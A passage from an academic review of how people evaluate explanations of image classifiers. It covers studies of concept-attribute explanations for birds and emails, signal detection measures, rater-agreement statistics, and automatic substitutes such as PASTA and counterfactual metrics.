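4. *Editable attributes.* They saw the same display and could click a box to change it, which updated the label if the change was large enough.

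The model's label was right for eight of the ten photographs and wrong for two. Participants knew that the model could make mistakes, but received no feedback on their answers. The five most accurate people in each condition won a £5 bonus.

| Condition | All photographs | Model's label right | Model's label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
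| Attributes | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Editable attributes | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The three approximate figures follow from the other two columns and the eight-to-two split. They could be off by four or five points because the published percentages are rounded.

Overall, people in both attribute conditions did significantly better than people without support, and people who saw only the label did not. But neither attribute condition did significantly better than the label-only group, and that comparison is the direct test of whether the attributes made the difference. With about 85 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a real advantage of three or four points, so it leaves open whether the attributes add anything to the label.

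The last two columns show that the gains came from photographs the model labelled correctly. On these, all three supported groups did significantly better than the unaided group. When the model was wrong, all three seem to have done worse, although none of these differences was significant. Wrong labels seem to have misled people, and showing six boxes next to the label did not clearly prevent this. The evidence on wrong labels is thin because each person saw only two, drawn from a pool of four photographs.

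### What else differed between the groups

The instructions for the attribute groups also briefly taught bird identification. They listed the six attributes, marked the part of the bird each one refers to and named the species it indicates. The other two groups had only the example photographs that everyone saw. A person who has learned that Savannah sparrows have striped chests can apply this to every photograph without looking at the model's boxes. To separate the effect of the instructions from that of the explanations, the study would have needed a group that received the list and the label but no boxes.

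Bogani and colleagues also excluded 209 of the study's 551 participants, 196 of them for failing an attention check. These checks removed 130 people from the unaided group, about 60 per cent of it, but only nine from the group with editable attributes, about 10 per cent. The researchers suggest that unaided participants were not used to finding text on the screen and overlooked the instructions hidden in it. If the remaining unaided participants were unusually careful, their 73 per cent is higher than an ordinary group would reach, and the study understates the benefit of support.

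After the first 400 participants, the researchers stopped assigning people at random and instead assigned them to whichever conditions had too few. The results were the same when they analysed only the first 400, but that analysis doesn't correct for the uneven exclusions.

### When people correct the attributes

The attribute values in this model run from −1 to 1, and clicking a value changes it to 1 if it was negative or −1 if it was positive. One click changes a value of −0.2 for "striped chest" to 1, so a viewer who sees faint stripes can enter them only at full strength. Bogani and colleagues ruled out intermediate values because participants might have interpreted them differently.

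People changed 33 per cent of the attributes that the model had detected wrongly and 5 per cent of those it had detected correctly, so they were clearly responding to what they saw in the photographs. But correct attributes usually outnumber wrong ones, so even a low rate of mistaken changes can introduce many errors. If one of the six attributes were wrong on each of 100 photographs, people would, at these rates, correct 33 of the 100 wrong attributes and spoil 25 of the 500 correct ones. Some of the changes to correct attributes were probably experiments, because the instructions invited participants to explore how the label would change.

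Participants gave the right species on 88 per cent of the photographs where they changed at least one attribute, compared with 79 per cent of the others. The difference remained when the researchers left out people who never changed anything, so differences between those people and the rest don't fully explain it. This doesn't show that the changes caused the better answers, because participants chose which photographs to work on and may have made changes where the attributes were easiest to see.

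Wrong attributes may do more harm when people cannot correct them. Bogani and colleagues counted the wrong boxes, from zero to two, on each photograph that the model had labelled correctly. When participants could not edit the boxes, each additional error multiplied the odds of a right answer by an estimated 0.72. When they could edit them, the errors did no apparent harm. The difference between the two conditions was just significant, but neither effect was significant on its own, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. One possible explanation is that people who notice a false reason tend to reject the label too, while people who can fix the reason find that the label still holds.

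### The people who never clicked

Of the 86 people with editable attributes, 30 never changed one. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, the group's accuracy rose from 83 to 86 per cent, significantly better than the 79 per cent for the label alone (p = 0.049). From this comparison, they conclude that interaction with the model improves decisions.

The exclusion makes the comparison unfair because the people who clicked had selected themselves. They may have been more motivated or better at seeing the attributes. The label-only group still included people who would not have clicked, because nobody could identify and remove them.

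The published figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of self-selection. The whole group of 86 scored 83 per cent and the 56 who clicked scored 86 per cent, so the 30 who did not click must have scored about 77 per cent. Those 30 had seen the same boxes as the group that could not edit them, which averaged 82 per cent, so they seem to have been weaker at the task. Random assignment should put a similar share of such people in the group without editing. Removing them would raise that group's score to about 84 or 85 per cent, only one or two points below the people who clicked. Rounding could shift these numbers by a couple of points. Self-selection does not affect the comparison between the two complete attribute groups, which scored 83 per cent with editing and 82 per cent without, and this comparison gives no sign that editing helped.

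Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that self-selection explains everything, because the same exclusion made no comparable difference in their study of emails. That argument is weak, because extra effort could easily help more with identifying an unfamiliar sparrow than with judging an email, which people do every day.

They also attribute the gain from the exclusion primarily to better resistance to the model's errors, but more of it came from right labels. Accuracy rose from 60 to 65 per cent on wrong labels and from 89 to 91 per cent on right ones. Because there were four times as many right labels, they added about 1.6 points to the overall score, while wrong labels added about 1 point. Compared with the label-only group, the people who clicked were significantly better only when the model was right.

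Correcting attributes may also have lowered people's opinion of the model. On a seven-point scale, those who made changes gave a median rating of 4 for their agreement that the system could outperform a novice, compared with 5 in the label-only group. This was the only one of eight questions about trust with a significant difference, and the same self-selection affects it. People who had just corrected the model's mistakes could reasonably think less of it.

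### Emails with less clear-cut attributes

In the parallel study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The model again used six attributes, such as "time pressure", "problem alert" and "operational tone", and again labelled eight out of ten emails correctly. The researchers removed the senders' addresses so that participants could not use a cue that the model lacked.

| | Birds | Emails |
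|---|---|---|
| No support | 73% | 76% |
| Label only | 79% | 81% |
| Attributes | 82% | 83% |
| Editable attributes | 83% | 83% |
| Wrongly detected attributes that people changed | 33% | 22% |
| Correctly detected attributes that people changed | 5% | 9% |
| Accuracy on items where people changed an attribute | 88% | 82% |
| Accuracy on the other items | 79% | 83% |
| People who never changed an attribute | 30 of 86 | 31 of 87 |

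With emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, and their overall scores did not differ significantly. Participants were less selective in what they changed, and their changes had no detectable benefit. Bogani and colleagues conclude that attributes should be as objective and easy to identify as possible.

This is plausible, since a person can't reliably correct "operational tone" if careful readers disagree about what it means. The researchers' two annotators disagreed more often about the emails than about the birds. Some changes to email attributes that look like mistakes may therefore be reasonable differences of opinion.

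However, the two studies differ in much more than the clarity of their attributes. People have far more practice reading emails than identifying sparrows. Participants gave the highest possible confidence rating to 25 per cent of the emails and 12 per cent of the birds, so they had less reason to consult the model about emails. The email task also involved reading text rather than inspecting a photograph, and the two models made different errors. Any of these differences could explain why corrections were associated with better answers only for birds. Testing the effect of clarity would require showing two groups the same photographs, one with clear attributes and the other with vague ones.

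In the email study, when the model's label was wrong, people who saw the attributes answered correctly 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). With all participants included, this is the only significant accuracy advantage that either study found for attributes over the label alone. It does not fit the simple account that attributes help when they are clear, because the email study had the vaguer attributes. However, the result may well be a fluke, because the group that could edit the attributes showed no significant advantage of this kind and the wrong labels came from a pool of only six emails.

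### Did people verify the labels?

These results give limited support to Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help by letting people verify the label. In the bird study, people who saw attributes scored 82 or 83 per cent. Unaided people scored 73 per cent, and accepting every label from the model would have scored 80. People who saw attributes therefore met Fok and Weld's standard of beating both unaided people and the model, but they beat the model by only two or three points, and Bogani and colleagues report no test of that difference.

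If verification had produced the gain, people with attributes should have become better at telling right labels from wrong ones. People with boxes they could not edit accepted about five percentage points more of the right labels than the label-only group, and apparently about five points more of the wrong ones too. An explanation that only made the model more persuasive would have had the same effect. People with editable boxes rejected somewhat more of the wrong labels, 60 per cent compared with about 55, but this difference was not significant either.

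The weak result is surprising because the task was well suited to verification. It involved only two species and six attributes, every relevant body part was visible, and the instructions stated which species each attribute indicates. The predictor f gives the right label whenever it receives a species' listed values, so a wrong label meant that at least one box differed from the list. Participants who could edit the boxes would have seen the right label every time if they had set all six to the listed values.

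Participants fell far short of this. They left two-thirds of the wrongly detected attributes unchanged, and even those who used the feature left about half. Some may not have bothered to check, and others may have checked and seen nothing wrong. The renamed attribute "crested head" could have misled careful viewers. The model also detected this attribute least well, finding only 30 per cent of the annotated cases.

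The email study fits the theory better in one respect, because people who saw fixed attributes rejected more wrong labels without rejecting noticeably more right ones, which is what verification should produce. But Fok and Weld would hardly expect this result with emails, since a fraudulent email can have an ordinary tone and nobody can confirm fraud from a list of attributes like tone. The participants' own experience with emails may have helped them recognise when the listed attributes were a poor reason for the label.

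## Designing a human check and testing automatic substitutes

If 80 per cent of the attribute statements in a study are true, a participant who answers "true" every time scores 80 per cent without looking at a photograph. Accuracy therefore reflects both people's ability to tell true statements from false ones and their readiness to answer "true".

### Hits and false alarms

*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists adopted from radar research in the 1950s, separates the two. The *hit rate* is the share of true statements that a person calls true, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of false statements that she calls true. Here are two invented raters and someone who always answers "true":

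| | Rater A | Rater B | Always "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Accuracy if 50% of statements are true | 75% | 62.5% | 50% |
| Accuracy if 80% are true | 84% | 82% | 80% |
| Accuracy if 90% are true | 87% | 88.5% | 90% |
| d-prime | 1.53 | 1.12 | 0 |

When 80 per cent of the statements are true, A and B look almost equally good, although B accepts 70 per cent of the false ones. When 90 per cent are true, B looks better than A, and the person who never looks at the photographs does best.

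The theory assumes that each photograph gives the viewer an impression of how striped the chest is. These impressions vary. They form one bell curve for birds with striped chests and another, lower on the scale, for birds without them. The viewer answers "true" whenever her impression passes a cut-off that she sets herself. *D-prime* (d′) is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

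d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. This makes d′ 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53 for rater A and 1.64 − 0.52 = 1.12 for rater B. Lowering the cut-off raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but leaves d′ the same. If A lowered her cut-off until she matched B's hit rate of 0.95, her false-alarm rate would rise to about 0.54, well below B's 0.70.

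This helps with results that accuracy leaves unclear. In the dog experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people who saw nearest examples accepted more of both the right and the wrong labels. Their d-prime was about 0.39, compared with 0.47 without the examples, so they were, if anything, slightly worse at telling right from wrong. (These values come from group averages, so they are approximate.)

Each person has to judge enough false statements for this to work. Someone who judges only two can only have a false-alarm rate of 0, 0.5 or 1, and z is infinite at 0 and 1. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the number of "true" answers and 1 to the number of statements, which turns 10 hits out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11, or 0.95. It is better to make about half of the statements false. Researchers can then calculate accuracy for the mix of true and false statements they expect in practice, as in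 the table, provided people don't shift their cut-offs when the mix changes.

The false statements also have to be plausible. Hill and colleagues' comparison with random images gives a d′ of about 2.5, far above rater A's, mostly because the random images were easy to reject. For example, a false statement that a marsh finch has a red head is harder to reject than one that it has webbed feet.

### Getting the right answer by elimination

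Asking people to choose between two images avoids the problem of a habitual "true", and guessing should score 50 per cent. But people may still find the right image for the wrong reason, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, demonstrated. (The first author also led the 2021 experiment with wolves and huskies.)

They examined a task that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had used to compare the unnamed internal features of different networks. Participants see images that activate a feature strongly and images that barely activate it, then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. If the weak examples show corn and so does one of the new images, a participant can rule that image out and answer correctly without knowing what the feature responds to.

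To measure the effect of such clues, Colin and colleagues replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of the ranking, around position 25,000 of 50,000, which contain almost no information about the feature. They tested two networks of different designs, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 46 |
| Trials | 2,480 | 1,840 |
| Score with nearly uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
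| Zimmermann's score with the real examples | 83% | 80% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 23.0 | 26.4 |

Both scores with uninformative examples were significantly above 50 per cent. After subtracting each network's own baseline, ViT-B/32 appears easier to interpret than ResNet-50, which reverses their original ranking.

The baselines clearly differ, so it is unsafe to compare the raw scores. The reversed ranking is much less certain. Another common correction divides the gain by the maximum possible gain, which gives 23/40 = 57.5 per cent for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 = 56.9 per cent for ViT-B/32, practically a tie. Sampling error in the two baselines alone could also shift the 3.4-point gap by about three points in either direction. A study of whether people can identify what a feature responds to should not give credit for elimination, although knowing what a feature ignores is arguably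 part of understanding it.

### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that have no wrong image to eliminate. They first used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that converts an image network's internal numbers into a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at once and each, ideally, responds to one thing. They then selected the entries that mattered most for the image network's labels on 559 varied photographs.

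For each feature, participants saw a computer-generated image and nine photographs that strongly activate it, along with heatmaps of where it is active in the photographs. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to occur in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in a short phrase and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

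The click score compares the clicked point with a heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than the value at the click, and let m be the corresponding share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

0.5 · p/m if p is below m, and 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

Suppose a feature responds to a small striped chest, so that 80 per cent of the pixels lie below the average value and m = 0.8. A click on the chest with p = 0.95 scores 0.875, and a click on the sky with p = 0.40 scores 0.25.

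The paper treats 0.5 as chance, but random clicking would average 0.75 − m/2, or 0.35, for this feature. The random-click average is therefore lower for compact features than for spread-out ones. A person who doesn't understand the feature will probably click on the main object rather than at random, and this guess may often be good because the researchers chose features that matter for the label. The instructions warned participants that the feature need not belong to the main object, but nobody did the clicking task without an explanation, so how well this guess would score is unknown. Its score could differ between networks, which is the same fault the researchers found in the older task.

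Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions in two ways. *Plausibility* is the similarity, measured with CLIP, between a description and small crops from the nine photographs. Descriptions paired with crops for the wrong feature have an average plausibility of 0.19. *Agreement* is the similarity, measured with a language model, between different people's descriptions of the same feature. Plausibility is itself an automatic visual check. It measures whether "striped feathers" fits the crops, not whether the stripes activate the feature. They acknowledge that an outside model cannot establish the latter.

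### Results for six networks

Two of the six networks, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained on labelled images. The other four are *foundation models*, which are trained on very large collections of data and can be used for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learn from images with captions. All the networks are similar in size except ViT-S, which is smaller.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
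|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click score (out of 100) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models on clicks, plausibility and agreement, but the size of its lead on clicks depends on which heatmaps serve as the answer key. Scoring the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method cut ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model from 6.3 points to 1.4 and moved ViT-S from second place to fourth. CLIP's plausibility score may also be higher because CLIP did the scoring, although six other scoring models gave broadly similar results.

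Networks with more compact heatmaps scored higher on all three measures, which makes sense because a small highlighted area is easier to point to and name. Six networks are too few to support Colin and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to performance. They based this on finding no significant correlations with performance, but with six networks a correlation has to reach about ±0.8 to be significant, and the one between plausibility and labelling accuracy was −0.60.

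The confidence ratings did not follow the other scores. People were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on clicks and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Average confidence differed by only 0.3 points between networks, so this is weak evidence that people are systematically overconfident about some of them, but it is still a good reason not to use confidence as a measure of understanding. Confidence is useful to record alongside a scored answer, because a viewer who is confident in a wrong answer is less likely to look again.

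### An explanation from another image

Researchers can test whether people respond to the content of an explanation by swapping in one from a different image. Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer (2021) did this in *Bounded logit attention* for a method that marks the regions a classifier uses. They showed 62 unpaid volunteers photographs of cats, dogs and birds, each once with its own heatmap and once with the heatmap of a randomly chosen image, and asked which of the two systems behaved more reasonably. The volunteers chose the photograph's own heatmap 79 per cent of the time and the other image's heatmap 6 per cent of the time.

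The heatmaps clearly depended on the image. But a borrowed heatmap will often miss the animal, and people may have preferred the one that covered it. A program that outlined every animal and ignored the classifier would easily pass this test. The result is also a preference, because people were asked what seemed reasonable.

With attribute statements, how hard this control is depends on where the borrowed statement comes from. Viewers should easily reject a hill finch's list of attributes for a photograph of a marsh finch, but a list from another marsh finch is a harder test. If viewers can't tell which of the two marsh finch lists belongs to the photograph, the attributes may describe the species and not this particular bird.

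### An intruder image

An intruder test checks whether a group of images has anything in common that people can see. Participants get several images that a model groups under one attribute, plus one from outside the group, and pick the odd one out. With five images in total, guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) used this test for a CBM that learns its own unnamed attributes. Their 72 participants each answered 18 questions, in which they picked out the intruder, chose the image that would complete a group, or named the group. They did better with this model's groups than with those from an older method, BotCL. On the dataset with the largest difference for each task, they found the intruder 25 percentage points more often and the completing image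 64 points more often. The names they gave a group were also more alike.

An intruder can stand out for a reason unrelated to the attribute. If four striped finches sit among reeds and the plain one sits on a rock, people will find the intruder without looking at the birds' chests. The intruder should therefore match the others in everything except the attribute, so the plain-chested finch should also sit among reeds. Asking people to name the attribute as well, as De Santis and colleagues did, helps reveal whether they noticed the reeds.

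### A condition without an explanation

The most basic control is a group that sees everything except the explanation. The middle-ranked examples in Colin and colleagues' experiment come close to this, because they removed the informative part of the display and left the rest. People scored 60.0 per cent using what remained.

Everything else has to stay the same across groups, including the instructions, which differed in Bogani and colleagues' bird study. A simple alternative can be an even better comparison than no explanation, as sorted images were for Sixt and colleagues' counterfactuals.

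Removing the photographs tests whether a visual check of single statements depends on what people see. Many people would answer "true" to "the gull has a white belly" without seeing a photograph. If people score 70 per cent without photographs and 75 per cent with them, their scores depend mostly on what they already know about birds.

### When to offer "cannot tell"

If a study aims to find out which statements people can check, viewers should be able to answer "cannot tell", since otherwise guesses would look like judgements. It also helps to ask why they cannot tell, because the reason shows what to change. If a body part is hidden, they need another photograph. If a word is unfamiliar, the attribute needs a better name, and if the difference is too faint to see, the explanation needs a different attribute.

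A "not sure" option is less suitable for measuring how small a difference people can detect. People who feel that they are guessing are often right more than half the time, and the study would miss this if they chose "not sure" instead. Cautious people would also choose it more often, which brings back the differences in people's cut-off for saying yes that d′ is meant to remove. A study that needs to measure both what people can detect and when they feel unsure can require a yes or no and then ask whether it was a guess.

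Researchers should count "can't tell" answers instead of dropping them. Suppose a viewer is shown 100 statements, judges 60 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and can't tell for the other 30. She is right on 86 per cent of the statements she judged, but on only 60 per cent of all 100. If she gets 75 right and 25 wrong with another explanation method, that method scores 75 per cent on both measures, which is worse on the first and better on the second.

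### Reporting agreement between raters

Raw agreement has the same weakness as raw accuracy. If two people each answer "true" 80 per cent of the time at random, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of statements. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

With 90 per cent observed agreement, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.69 for these two people. It would be 0.80 if each had answered "true" half the time. The 90 per cent that Bogani and colleagues report for bird attributes is raw agreement, so it could correspond to either kappa or to another value. It is best to publish both kappa and raw agreement for each attribute, because in a pooled figure near-perfect agreement on "red head" can hide disagreement about "plain sides".

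For ratings on a scale, a *weighted* kappa counts 4 against 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. The *intraclass correlation* estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters. It has one version for a single rater and another for the average of several, and the two can differ greatly. If the single-rater value is 0.1, the average of 24 people's ratings has a reliability of (24 × 0.1)/(1 + 23 × 0.1) = 0.73. That is reliable enough for comparing explanations, but a person who uses a classifier is usually alone when looking at the explanation, and one person's rating would be close to noise.

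A human check needs several answers per item to measure agreement, and many different items to represent the whole model fairly. Colin and colleagues tested between 545 and 1,305 features per network with clicks and collected repeated descriptions for only about 300 of them. This division is sensible because even a hundred opinions on one attribute provide no information about another.

### PASTA: predicting what people will rate highly

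Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to predict the results automatically. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) built a system to do this, called PASTA, in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. It uses 1,000 photographs of indoor scenes, everyday objects, cats, dogs, cars and monuments, with explanations from 14 heatmap methods and six attribute-based ones. Twenty-four trained annotators produced 633,000 ratings from 1 to 5, about 26,000 per person.

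The annotators answered six questions about the explanations. A small network learned to predict the most common of five people's ratings from numbers that a model such as CLIP or SigLIP computes from the explanation. The test used images and explanation methods not used in training. The table gives agreement with that rating as weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

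| What the annotators rated | Automatic score (SigLIP version) | One annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Does it match how I would explain the class? | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Can it be trusted? | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Is it easy to understand? | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Could most people understand it? | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| How much did it change after a slight edit to the image? | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| How much did it change after a strong edit? | 0.17 | 0.80 |

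The automatic score has some value for the first two questions and little for the others. Comparing it with a human annotator somewhat favours the annotator, because each annotator's own rating helped determine the most frequent one. If five people chose ratings at random, each would match the most frequent rating about 46 per cent of the time instead of 20.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared PASTA with an older benchmark of human expectations and report consistent rankings. Guided backpropagation ranks last of three methods on both. But RISE ranks ahead of Grad-CAM on the older benchmark and very slightly behind it on PASTA.

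As in Luss and colleagues' survey, none of the questions has a right answer, so a high rating doesn't mean that an explanation is true. Kazmierczak and colleagues also tested the heatmaps' faithfulness by covering parts of the images and comparing the change in the classifier's output with what the heatmaps had marked. The ratings were almost unrelated to faithfulness, with a strongest correlation of 0.11. Noise in the faithfulness measures could partly explain the weak correlation, but a high rating is no evidence that a heatmap is faithful.

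Another of their experiments shows what can happen when a method aims for high ratings. They changed RISE, which tests random masks over an image, so that it weighted each mask by

λ · (PASTA score) + (1 − λ) · (classifier's score).

With λ = 1, only the predicted rating counted. The resulting heatmaps tended to be large, and they marked some areas without justification and left out others. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that such an explanation neglects what the classifier does.

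For attribute-based explanations, PASTA computes its score from the class label and a sentence listing the attributes, without using the photograph. "Striped chest" therefore gets the same score whether the chest in the photograph is striped or plain. This means PASTA can't replace a visual check of attributes, however well it predicts ratings.

### Metrics for counterfactuals

Counterfactual explanations have their own automatic measures, such as how many attributes changed and by how much. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of these measures with human ratings. The study used tabular data rather than images, with records of mushrooms, people's eating habits and weight, and heart patients. A counterfactual might change a mushroom's odour and gill colour so that the classifier's output changes from "poisonous"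 to "edible".

Each of the 167 participants in the analysis rated 12 of the 85 counterfactuals for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail, and could also answer "I don't know". Across all 85, only one of the seven metrics correlated significantly with the combined rating, at 0.31. It measures how much closer the changed record lies to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class. The other six had correlations between -0.1 and 0.1.

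Individual datasets gave stronger but conflicting results. For mushrooms, several measures of the number and size of the changes correlated negatively with the ratings, at between −0.38 and −0.64. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. However, 1 was the most favourable answer on their scale and 4 the least, and they don't mention reversing it. If they used the scale as printed, people preferred more and larger changes. The significant correlations for the weight data were mostly positive, and the heart disease data had no significant correlations.

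The researchers also tried all 127 combinations of the metrics with five kinds of prediction model, and on average every kind did worse than always predicting the mean human rating. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. The results are good evidence that these metrics can't replace human ratings, but they don't rule out a modest relationship between the two.

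The mismatch could be larger for edited images. The participants saw every change highlighted in a table and described in words, while someone comparing two photographs of a finch has to find the change first.

### Predicting preference and predicting verification

A system that predicts ratings could be useful for choosing between two equally true explanations, but it is unsuitable for deciding whether people will catch a false one. "The chest is striped" is short and easy to understand, so people who don't look carefully may rate it highly even for a bird with a plain chest. "The undertail is buff" may get a low rating even when it is true and visible.

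To test an automatic substitute for human verification, researchers would need statements about each photograph that are reliably known to be true or false, with about half of them false, and people's judgments of those statements. The substitute would then have to predict, for new photographs and new attributes, which true statements people accept and which false ones they reject. It should also predict better than a simple rule that always gives the average hit rate and false-alarm rate. Neither PASTA nor the counterfactual metrics have been tested this way. Yu and Grauman's method comes closer because it at least predicts which differences people can see.
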